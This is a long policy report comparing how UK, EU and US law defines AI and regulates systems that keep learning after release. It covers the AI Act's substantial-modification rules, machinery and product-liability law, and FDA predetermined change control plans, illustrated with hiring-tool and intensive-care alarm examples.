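The UK government gave learning a more prominent place in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of defining it formally. "Adaptivity" is a slightly misleading word, because the white paper applied it to systems that developers train once, such as a chatbot that never changes after release, as well as to those they train continually. The government was concerned that training produces behaviour nobody explicitly programmed, which makes a system's results hard to explain.

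This description did not lead to a general AI statute. In February 2024 the government confirmed that it would leave AI oversight to existing regulators, who would apply non-statutory principles. The Labour government elected that July announced plans for binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, which would make capability, rather than adaptivity, the trigger for oversight.

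### Does a memory file count as self-learning?

It is harder to say whether the office agent used what recital 12 calls a "self-learning capability". Its weights were frozen throughout, but after failing to order paper, it succeeded because it had written a note about the missing code.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read the adaptiveness clause as covering in-context learning, the accumulation of memory and adjustment in response to feedback. They give little argument for this reading, but the European Commission's guidelines support it on memory. The guidelines describe adaptiveness as a change in the system's behaviour, after which the system may produce different results "for the same inputs". The paper order fits this description almost perfectly. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, not a model, and the memory store is part of the system.

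Other people who work with these systems already use the word this way. Tablan and colleagues describe their bank agent as learning "without making changes to the model weights". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes agents as keeping persistent memory to learn, adapt and correct their errors. Neither description has legal force, but a court might find them useful evidence of the word's ordinary meaning.

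Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject this usage as a "myth". They argue that a model isn't learning in the machine-learning sense when software fetches stored text and places it in the prompt, because the model's parameters stay the same. They fear that lawmakers who think an agent evolves will demand recertification when "the system has not changed at all". Regulators may also neglect the decisions that developers do make, such as what to store, which notes the search retrieves and how the system prompt tells the model to use them.

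The Commission's wording could support this view, because "the same inputs" depends on what counts as input. If only the manager's request counts, the input was identical both times and the system changed. If everything the model reads counts, the note was part of the input, so the inputs differed and the model responded to each. The first reading could cover too much, because a customer database also gives a different answer to the same query after a clerk corrects an address, and few people would call that self-learning.

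The database comparison is a good one, but the office agent drew a lesson from its own failure and later acted on it, whereas the clerk decided what the database would store. It would be sensible to treat instructions that an employee types in as configuration, and rules that the agent derives from experience as self-learning. Osmond and Jego's claim that nothing has changed is true only if "the system" means the model. Corrections stored in memory made the bank agent that Tablan and colleagues tested far more successful, which matters to anyone relying on an earlier test. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition of an agentic system includes "adapting its behaviour based on human feedback".

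But Nannini and colleagues probably go too far by counting in-context learning as adaptiveness. Nearly every product built on a language model would then be adaptive, so the term would hardly distinguish one from another.

This dispute remains open. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents or about behaviour that changes while a system runs. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The answer makes no practical difference under Article 3(1), because the office agent is an AI system whether or not it adapts. It matters where a duty depends on similar wording, as some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do.

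### Five systems under each definition

Applying these definitions to particular systems makes it easier to see how little they depend on learning. The benefits rule in the table is a few lines of code that pay a fixed sum to any household below a certain income. Analysts fitted the credit score to old loan records once, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The chatbot keeps nothing between conversations. The agent is the office agent with its notes, and the recommender adjusts its weights throughout the day as people click on videos.

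| System | Does it learn in use? | OECD (2023) | EU Article 3(1) | Section 238(g) | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | UK white paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written benefits rule | No | Probably not AI | Not AI | Arguable | Probably not AI | Not AI |
| Logistic regression credit score | No | Probably AI | Disputed | Probably AI | Probably AI | Arguable |
| Frozen chatbot | Only within a conversation | AI | AI | AI | Probably AI | AI |
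| Agent with memory | Disputed | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Recommender updated online | Yes | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |

No court has confirmed these readings of the texts. The benefits rule is arguable under section 238(g) because, as Mark Dalton observes in the handbook, the "set of techniques" clause is vague enough to include rule-based software. The chatbot is slightly doubtful because the 2021 statute lists predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content, though Walker thinks the definition still covers generative AI.

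The chatbot learns almost nothing in use and the recommender learns constantly, yet their classifications under the definitions are nearly the same. Nearly all the uncertainty about what counts as AI concerns the benefits rule and the credit score, neither of which learns in use.

The OECD column is the least certain. Margaret Mitchell, another contributor to the handbook, argues that "infers" is a poor test. She says rule-based programs that most people would call AI do not infer anything, while a traditional weather forecast based on physics equations seems to meet the definition.

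### The simple systems that the Commission leaves out

Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The European Commission's guidelines go further from paragraph 41 onward, excluding some systems that the Commission admits can infer in a narrow way. They also exclude basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database; classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula; and simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

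Excluding conventional software is a reasonable aim. The definition in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act came with a list of techniques that included general statistics, and critics objected that it would cover a great deal of conventional software. But the exclusions are inconsistent. The guidelines count "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet the chess program they exclude works by searching ahead.

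In the Commission's interpretation, learning in use is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be AI. One of its examples is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. Such systems may adjust themselves automatically and still fall outside the definition, because the adjustments improve computing performance and do not change how the system makes decisions.

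The exclusion that matters most concerns logistic regression, which many lenders use to estimate the chance that a borrower will default:

*p*(default) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *x* is a list of facts about the borrower, such as income and past late payments, *w* lists a weight for each fact, and *b* is a constant. Analysts choose the formula in advance, and the data determine only the numbers *w* and *b*. Lenders often convert the result into a scorecard that awards or deducts points. Poretschkin shows one on which a borrower gains 8 points for having no recent payments 30 to 59 days late and loses 29 for having two or more.

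Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve or accelerate "linear or logistic regression methods" from the definition of AI, on the ground that they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin finds this hard to reconcile with recital 12, under which the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing. It is also unclear whether the paragraph excludes regression models themselves or only tools that speed up the calculation. By contrast, an earlier draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique.

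Poretschkin grades systems by how far data shaped them during development. At level 0, people write every rule. At level 1, the numbers in a fixed formula are derived from data. At level 2, data determine which options are used from a list people have drawn up, such as a list of facts about a borrower. At level 3, data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree. At level 4, they also shape the system's internal representation of its inputs, as in a large language model. If the guidelines do exclude regression, level 1 is probably outside the law and level 3 is probably inside it, while level 2 is uncertain.

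This scale measures only learning in development. A frozen chatbot is at the top of it but at the bottom of the scale that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for learning in use. A logistic regression that refits its weights every night would be at level 1 on the development scale, although it is a clear case of parameter-based learning.

Poretschkin then built two scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, an algorithm divided incomes and other figures into bands and selected the most useful facts. For the second, people did this by hand. Both scorecards used logistic regression for the final step. The first reached level 3 and the second only level 1.

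The two scorecards performed almost identically. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the automated scorecard rated the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time and the manual one did so 85.0% of the time. Their average precision scores, which give more weight to finding the rare defaulters, were 0.374 and 0.360. Yet if the definition excludes regression, only the automated scorecard is an AI system.

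This exclusion is awkward because the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. A refused applicant loses the same loan whether or not staff drew the bands, and a lender could escape the Act by having staff draw them, while losing very little accuracy. The exclusion therefore does badly on two of the tests for a trigger, tracking harm and resisting evasion. Reading the guidelines to count fitting numbers to data as inference would close this gap, but it would also bring a lot of traditional statistics back under the Act.

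The definition of AI also affects what public registers include. Some governments list the algorithms their agencies use, and the AI Act creates an EU database for high-risk systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) relays a warning from Soizic Pénicaud and the Spanish group IA Ciudadana. If a register adopts the Act's definition and that definition excludes rule-based automation, the register will omit deterministic programs that score people or decide who is eligible for benefits. A family could then lose its income because of an error in the rules of a program that the register doesn't list.

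### From definition to duty

Meeting a definition of AI usually has few consequences by itself. The European Commission expects that "the vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Duties depend on further conditions, such as whether a system involves a prohibited practice, a high-risk use or a use covered by the transparency rules. For the frozen chatbot, the Act may require little more than a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine. Falling outside the definition matters much more, because the high-risk duties don't apply to a credit scorecard that is not AI.

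The American definitions have even less to do with product regulation. Section 238(g) helped the Department of Defense set up a central AI office and track its spending. A defence contractor may want its software labelled AI because the label can bring funding, and Adams and colleagues warn of "AI washing", or passing off conventional software as AI. A European lender, by contrast, has an incentive to avoid the label.

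Colorado's 2024 AI Act shows that a law can define AI without mentioning learning in use. The legislature copied most of the OECD's revised definition but dropped the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. The law's main duties applied to systems used for consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, whether or not those systems changed after release.

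## What does EU law require of products that keep learning?

The AI Act has special rules for systems that keep learning after release, but they apply only to systems that are high-risk for some other reason, such as being used in hiring. If the office agent's maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the agent can collect notes for years without these rules applying. EU machinery law comes much closer to using learning as a trigger, and new liability rules require courts to consider learning after a product has hurt someone.

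### How the AI Act treats a system that changes

The Act deals with change in four steps.

1. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment. The provider of a hiring tool does this itself, without an outside body.
2. The system later changes. Under Article 3(23), this is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment, and if the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed.
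3. After a substantial modification, the Act treats the system as a new one that needs a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that under general EU product guidance the maker need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.
4. Learning gets an exception. Under Article 43(4), learned changes are not substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

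Without the exception, a system that retrains every night might need a new assessment each time. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes the relevant kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

"Pre-determined" presumably means that the provider sets limits on the changes, which is also how Schnurr reads it. It can hardly mean that the provider predicts every change, because a system with entirely predictable changes would have nothing to learn. Suppose a provider documents that nightly retraining will keep the shortlisting rates of men and women within five percentage points of each other. If the gap grows from two points to four, the change is within the plan, but if it grows to seven, the tool has probably undergone a substantial modification, even though nobody deliberately altered it.

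The exception adds less than it seems to, since Article 3(23) already excludes all planned changes. It mainly confirms that a provider can plan for learning, as long as it writes the plan down. The provider also decides how much change the plan allows, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice because a broad first assessment means fewer new ones later. No outsider has to approve the plan's limits before a hiring tool goes on sale.

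The recital is slightly stricter than the article because it calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, not only when it does. Recitals aren't legally binding, but the difference could matter for retraining, since providers often can't tell what retraining has done until they test the result.

Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also design them to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs become part of the data it learns from. Suppose the applicant screener retrained every night on recruiters' decisions, and at first scored people with gaps in their employment history slightly too low. Recruiters interview the highest-scoring applicants first, so they would see few people with gaps and hire even fewer. Retraining on those decisions would lower such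 people's scores further, and nobody would find out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

A frozen hiring screener can develop the same feedback loop, though more slowly, if its vendor retrains it once a year on recruiters' decisions. It is debatable whether such a product "continues to learn". But Article 10 requires providers of all high-risk systems trained on data to look for biases of this kind, so the gap in coverage is probably small.

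The test for substantial modification will also determine when older systems become subject to the Act's high-risk duties. They are exempt until their design changes significantly, and recital 177 equates such a change with a substantial modification. But an older tool may never have had a conformity assessment, so there would be no record of which changes its provider planned.

### Six changes to a hiring tool

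Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Unless the provider anticipated all these changes in its assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification, because the tool has a new purpose, new kinds of data and a new function.

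Smaller changes are harder to classify. The first four rows in this table are Schnurr's variants, and the last two apply the same test to memory and tools.

| Change | Does the tool learn from its own use? | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | No | Unclear, because the purpose grows but stays within the same listed use |
| HR retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications | Arguably | Only if the effects go beyond what the provider planned and affect compliance |
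| HR changes how much each criterion counts and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | No | Probably not, if the provider assessed the full range of settings |
| The vendor swaps in a newer general-purpose model | No | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it |
| The vendor adds a memory that stores lessons from recruiters' corrections | Yes, if stored notes count as learning | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it |
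| The vendor lets the tool search the web for information about candidates | No | Very probably |

Schnurr points out that even retraining on fresh data of the same kind may shift performance between demographic groups. If a large local employer closed during the year, for example, the new applications might come from much older people than before. Even if the retraining is described as routine, what matters is whether the provider's assessment allowed for a shift of that size.

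Changing the criteria doesn't alter the model's weights, code or training data, but it can still do harm. If HR gives more importance to unbroken employment, parents and carers will rank lower. The vendor built the settings page, so it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee customers using it, but it may not have tested every setting they could choose.

The new model is the biggest technical change in Schnurr's four variants, and it involves no learning in use. The exception in Article 43(4) therefore fits it badly, because the vendor is replacing a component and the system is not "automatically adapting". The vendor would do better to rely on the general rule for planned changes, for instance by stating in the first assessment which tests any replacement model must pass.

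A tool changes when its vendor adds a memory feature, and again when the tool writes notes to that memory. Schnurr lists changes that may alter a system's risks while its model stays the same, including extra data sources, external tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts. Adding a memory store belongs on that list. The notes can also create risks. Suppose a recruiter twice rejects candidates who live far from the shop, and the tool records a rule to prefer people who live nearby. In a segregated city, that rule could exclude most applicants from an ethnic minority, even though the model hasn't changed.

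The dispute over whether stored notes count as learning matters little for re-assessment. Under either reading, the vendor can plan for notes in the first assessment, and notes that go beyond the plan can be a substantial modification. The dispute matters much more for feedback loops, because Article 15(4) covers only systems that "continue to learn". If Osmond and Jego are right that a memory file is not learning, the vendor has no Article 15(4) duty for the rule about distance. Planning for notes would be difficult in practice. Some of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested first improved and then got worse under the same memory process, so a vendor could not safely promise limits based on a short trial.

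### Who has to act, and on which system

A customer takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a system or makes a tool high-risk by changing its purpose. The original vendor normally has to help. The European Union clarified in the Digital Omnibus that this help includes, where relevant, telling the customer about the system's known limitations and failure modes.

This works if someone has decided to change the tool. It is less clear what happens if the tool drifts outside its planned limits by learning from the retailer's recruiters. The vendor designed the learning process and the retailer supplied the experience, but neither changed the tool in the ordinary sense, and the Act doesn't specify which of them has modified the system.

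An update to one AI system can also cause trouble in others that stay the same. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI products from different vendors. One estimates how risky an operation will be for a patient. The others use its score, directly or indirectly, to advise on anaesthetic doses, set alarm thresholds on the ward and allocate beds. The first vendor retrains its product on data from more patients, under a plan it declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. That update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the ward alarm's vendor tested it with the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Under the Act, each system is assessed separately, and none of the four would clearly need a new assessment.

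According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, EU medical device law has no equivalent to the exemption for learning systems in Article 43(4) of the AI Act. The changes a diagnostic tool makes as it learns could therefore satisfy the AI Act but still require its maker to go back to the outside body that approved it.

The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification should eventually settle some of these cases, but they were still forthcoming when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He wants them to list changes that do and do not qualify, and to keep routine updates outside the rule as far as possible. Many software companies would like that too. His paper belongs to a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft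 were among the members that gave the series support or input, though CERRE states that the companies bear no responsibility for the content. One of Schnurr's suggestions would make the rule stricter. He proposes a periodic check on whether many small updates, none of them substantial alone, have together become a substantial modification.

### Machinery law makes learning a trigger

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is the clearest example in EU law of learning ability triggering oversight. Makers of most machines may assess their own products, but makers of six categories must involve an outside body, according to the European Parliament's summary. Four of the categories are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with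 such systems built in.

A system that keeps learning needs an outside assessment only if it also performs a safety function. For example, a camera that stops a robot arm when someone walks into its work area performs a safety function, so its maker needs an outside assessment if the camera keeps learning to recognise people. The maker of a packing robot that learns to grip boxes faster does not need one, as long as a conventional system handles the robot's emergency stops.

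Recital 54 of the law, officially *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), explains the reasoning. The previous law listed products according to how people would use or misuse them, or how important their protective function was. The recital argues that some new designs may be riskier whatever their intended use, and it names self-evolving safety systems as an example. This departs from the AI Act's reliance on intended purpose. But the reasons the recital gives are data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, not change after release, and a frozen model can have all four.

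Machines that evolve and operate with some autonomy also have to meet design requirements, whether or not the learning affects a safety function. The maker must assess the hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Launer and Karrasch, two lawyers at Osborne Clarke, add in their presentation *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (2026) that such a machine must not move outside its defined area or shift the limits of its safety functions, and must record data on safety-related decisions. People must also remain able to intervene (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). Machinery law thus sets some of the limits on learning that the AI Act largely leaves to the provider.

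### Does a frozen model have "self-evolving behaviour"?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and specialists disagree about whether the term covers a model that learned during development and was frozen before sale. Most machine-learning products use such models, so the answer determines whether the rule applies to a few unusual machines or to nearly every machine that uses a trained model for safety.

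Two testing organisations favour the broad reading. Intertek (2025) argues that the risk is present whether or not training continues, because a trained model behaves in ways nobody explicitly programmed. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition that includes systems trained only before use. The institute's certification arm is one of the bodies that can carry out the compulsory assessments, so its definition will influence decisions.

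Launer and Karrasch take the narrow view that the rule does not cover a fully trained system that no longer develops. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of German certification companies, takes the same view in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026).

All of them have an interest in how the law is read. Intertek and the Danish institute sell assessments, and the broad reading would bring them more customers. Launer and Karrasch advise machine makers, who would rather avoid the expense of being assessed. TÜV AI.Lab argued that machinery should stay fully under the AI Act, and its case was stronger if machinery law did not cover frozen models.

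The recitals offer support for both a narrow reading of "self-evolving", which covers only products that keep learning, and a broad one, which also covers frozen models. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen vision model meets the first condition, since it can no longer learn, but arguably not the second, because no programmer wrote its rules for recognising a person. Recital 32, however, refers to risks that arise during a product's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour, and a frozen model's behaviour does not evolve. The narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", while the broad one better fits the reasons in recital 54, so a court could reasonably choose either.

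A machine with a frozen model and a memory may be easier to classify, because the legal text refers to behaviour, not weights. If a warehouse robot records where people usually walk and uses those records to decide where to slow down, its safety behaviour evolves after sale, so it would probably be covered even on the narrow reading.

The European Commission has not yet settled the matter. It set up a group to draft a guide to the Regulation, and the Commission's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025) shows that a 41-member subgroup was due to produce texts on AI safety functions and software by January 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission had by then released four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, but the drafting group had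 not fully approved the AI draft. The finished guide will not be binding, as the Commission confirmed in its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

The dispute may matter less for some products. Devices that detect people are in a second group of machinery products. Their makers can assess the products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The minutes of that April meeting record concern that existing standards cover AI only partly. Until better standards exist, the maker of a frozen safety camera may need an outside assessment under either reading.

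### Machinery moves out of the AI Act's main rules

Learning can also indirectly make a machine's AI high-risk under the AI Act. Article 6(1) classifies an AI safety component as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment, and machinery law requires one for self-evolving safety components.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. AI in products under Section A has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, which include aircraft and cars, the Act leaves nearly all the requirements to the sector's own law. A learning safety camera on a robot arm can still be high-risk, but Articles 15(4) and 43(4) no longer apply to it directly.

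The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty on feedback loops, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They do not have to reflect the Act's exception for learned changes. Machinery law has its own test of substantial modification, which is harder to meet. An unplanned change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and must also require significant new protective measures. The test has no separate exception for learning, but it already excludes planned changes.

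Before the Omnibus passed, the European Parliament wanted sector rules to replace the Act's requirements for products under all twelve product laws that TÜV AI.Lab analysed. TÜV AI.Lab warned against this. It found that eleven of the laws contained no requirements specific to AI, and it predicted a gap of five to ten years before sector rules could replace the Act's. In the end only machinery moved to sector rules, and its new rules are due the day the Act's duties for AI in regulated products begin. If the Commission meets that deadline, there should be no gap. If it is late, machinery will have only its existing rules on self-evolving and autonomous machines, and on the narrow reading most of those exclude frozen models.

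Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added to the Act, contains the code for outside bodies that assess systems which "learn from their environment". Agentic AI is listed separately, among "emerging" technologies, and the learning code appears to exclude systems covered there, so a body authorised to assess learning systems might not be authorised to assess an agent with a memory. Many learning products will fall under neither code. The list covers AI in biometrics and in the remaining Section A products. It does not cover hiring tools, whose providers assess themselves, and it no longer covers machinery.

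### Liability after an accident

Two other EU laws mention learning but don't use it to classify products. One is the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it explicitly treats software as a product. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release.

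If a robot lawnmower learns to cut across a path to save time and injures a child, its manufacturer could not easily avoid liability by proving that the mower was safe when it went on sale. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist at that point, but not if the defect comes from software still within their control, for example because they can send the product updates. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

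Article 7 refers to acquiring new features as well as to learning, so a court may not need to decide whether a memory file counts as learning. Proving what the product had learned could be harder. Launer and Karrasch note that a manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence if the injured person has a plausible claim. If it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. A company that lets its products overwrite their memory files may struggle to show what state a product was in when an accident happened.

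The Directive would not help most people harmed in the report's two main examples. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves, so neither a job applicant rejected by the screener nor a firm whose office agent ordered four thousand boxes of paper could use the Directive against the product's maker.

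The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, aims to prevent harm from consumer products where no more specific EU safety law deals with the risk. Article 6 lists what makers and authorities must consider when they judge whether a product is safe, including, where the nature of the product requires it, its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The word "predictive" makes this broader than Article 7 of the liability law. A frozen model in a toy or a baby monitor makes predictions even though it learns nothing after sale, so its maker could not avoid this part of the assessment by saying that training had ended. The regulation can also affect liability, because a court deciding whether a product is defective must take relevant safety requirements into account.

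## How do US rules treat systems that keep learning?

The United States has no general rule for AI that learns after release. Regulators that do address learning mostly ask whether someone foresaw a change and tested it. The Food and Drug Administration approves plans for future changes to medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration has left learning systems to researchers for now, and Colorado included an exception for planned learning in a law that never took effect. Other US rules depend on different properties, such as a weapon's autonomy or the amount of compute used to train a model.

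### Locked and adaptive medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices, including diagnostic software, may be sold in the US. In April 2019 it published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, that distinguished "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it might pass a scan as healthy in March and flag the same scan in June.

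The FDA describes adaptation in two stages. The algorithm first learns how to change, for example from new cases, and the update comes later, when the new version goes into use. The maker can run tests between the two stages. A device that learns all week and updates on Sunday night is therefore much easier to oversee than one that updates after every patient.

"Locked" is close to "frozen", but a frozen chatbot meets only half of the FDA's definition of "locked". It does not change with use, but its answers vary partly at random, and the definition also requires the same output each time for the same input. The definition suits an image classifier better.

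By 2019 the FDA had approved several AI products, typically with locked algorithms. Its ordinary rules required a new application for any change that significantly affected a device's performance, safety or effectiveness. An adaptive device could make such a change every night, and no maker could file applications that often. But exempting learned changes would have let devices drift away from what the agency had approved, so the FDA proposed to review the expected changes in advance.

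The paper sorted software into four risk categories, based on how serious the patient's condition was and how much the software's output mattered to the treatment. Learning did not affect the category, so locked software that diagnosed a critical condition was in the highest, and software that learned constantly but only informed the care of a minor complaint was in the lowest. Under the FDA's scheme, learning affected when a device needed checking again, and intended use determined how strict the check was.

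### What a change plan contains

The FDA had warned that it might need new legal powers, and Congress provided them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application and, if the FDA approves the plan, make the changes it describes without applying again. The section also covers devices that don't learn and devices that don't use AI.

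The FDA explained how this works for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance that it reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that doesn't follow it will have to persuade the agency some other way. A plan has three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the maker expects from it. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker should also state how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own.
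2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the scores that a new version must reach, chosen before anyone has seen the results.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

A maker that wants to change a device first checks whether the change is in the plan. If it is, and the maker follows the protocol exactly, the maker only has to document the change in its own quality records. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same test in the August 2025 version. If the change is not in the plan, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new application. A listed change that departs from the protocol will probably need one too. Changing the plan also generally requires another application.

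A device that departs from the plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. The FDA can seize it or go to court.

A plan also can't change a device's intended use. The 2019 paper had discussed letting plans do this within limits, for example by extending software from adults to children, but Congress ruled it out.

An American medical device maker has to get the FDA to accept both the limits for planned learning and the tests before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of an EU hiring tool sets its own limits.

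### An intensive-care alarm with limits

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels of intensive care patients. It sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

The plan therefore requires the new version to have a significantly lower false-alarm rate and to keep its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank. If the original sensitivity were 92% and the margin two percentage points, the new version would have to detect at least 90% of real emergencies.

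The maker retrains the model, tries it on recordings of 1,000 emergencies and finds that it detects 91.5%. That looks safe, but a test on 1,000 cases is not exact. A standard formula gives the lower end of the plausible range, where *p* is the measured sensitivity and *n* is the number of emergencies:

lower limit = *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With these numbers the lower limit is about 89.8%, just under 90%, so the new version fails. If the maker had tested 4,000 emergencies and found the same 91.5%, the lower limit would have been 90.6% and it would have passed. So the amount of testing can decide whether an update is allowed, even when the measured performance is the same. These calculations treat the original 92% as exact, which a real analysis would not.

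Each update is compared with the original device, not the latest version. If each update could instead lose two percentage points compared with the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 92% to 82%. A fixed baseline prevents this, at least for the quantities the plan measures. Schnurr's proposal for a periodic check on small updates to high-risk systems in the EU addresses the same danger.

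Congress added a similar safeguard for competitors. Makers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made under the plan. A modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

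Suppose that retraining leaves the alarm as accurate as before but unexpectedly enables it to predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker can't advertise this ability under the plan, because the protocol contains no test for predictions. The maker needs to file a new application, even though the ability could save lives.

The FDA's other examples draw the line in much the same way.

| Hypothetical device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
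|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Running on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
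| Imaging system that highlights possible cancer | Processing images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy | Use on patients outside the original population |

Whether a change involves learning explains very little about how this table classifies it. Adding a smartphone involves no learning, yet it belongs in the plan because it could affect how well the software works. The two ventilator changes involve the same retraining and differ only in the method of testing.

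### Does any approved device learn in use?

The FDA is willing in principle to approve a device that updates itself. Its guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning", as well as changes that people make. But the agency notes that automatic updates add complexity, suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them, and urges makers to talk to it before applying.

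There is less evidence that such devices are on the market. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had approved change plans through all three of its main routes to market, so manufacturers are using the plans, but this doesn't show how many do or for what. None of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance updates itself. In five of them the manufacturer retrains the model and tests it before release, and in the sixth it adds support for new smartphones. These examples suggest what the agency expects, but they aren't a record of what it has approved. Still, the plans may so far have done more to speed up ordinary updates than to bring adaptive devices into hospitals.

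Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, asserts that clinical AI systems "learn continuously" but does not identify an approved device that does. The paper's main real-world example is software that hospitals installed before the COVID-19 pandemic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the pandemic changed who was in hospital and how staff treated them, several of these models began to underestimate the risk for patients with unusual symptoms. The change in patients could explain this even if the models had not learned anything after they were installed.

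Chakraborty makes a better case against the FDA's guidance, which does not specify how to measure safety over time. One proposed measure is the calibration error at time *t*:

ECE(*t*) = average of |predicted risk at time *t* − true risk at time *t*|

If the software gives a group of patients a 10% risk and 25% of them fall ill, its calibration error for that group is 15 percentage points. A simulated hospital used a model for twelve months while the frequency of the condition it predicted slowly changed. The model ranked patients equally well throughout, placing a patient who developed the condition above one who did not about 83% of the time. But its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12 after the fourth month, and by the sixth it had crossed the safety limit.

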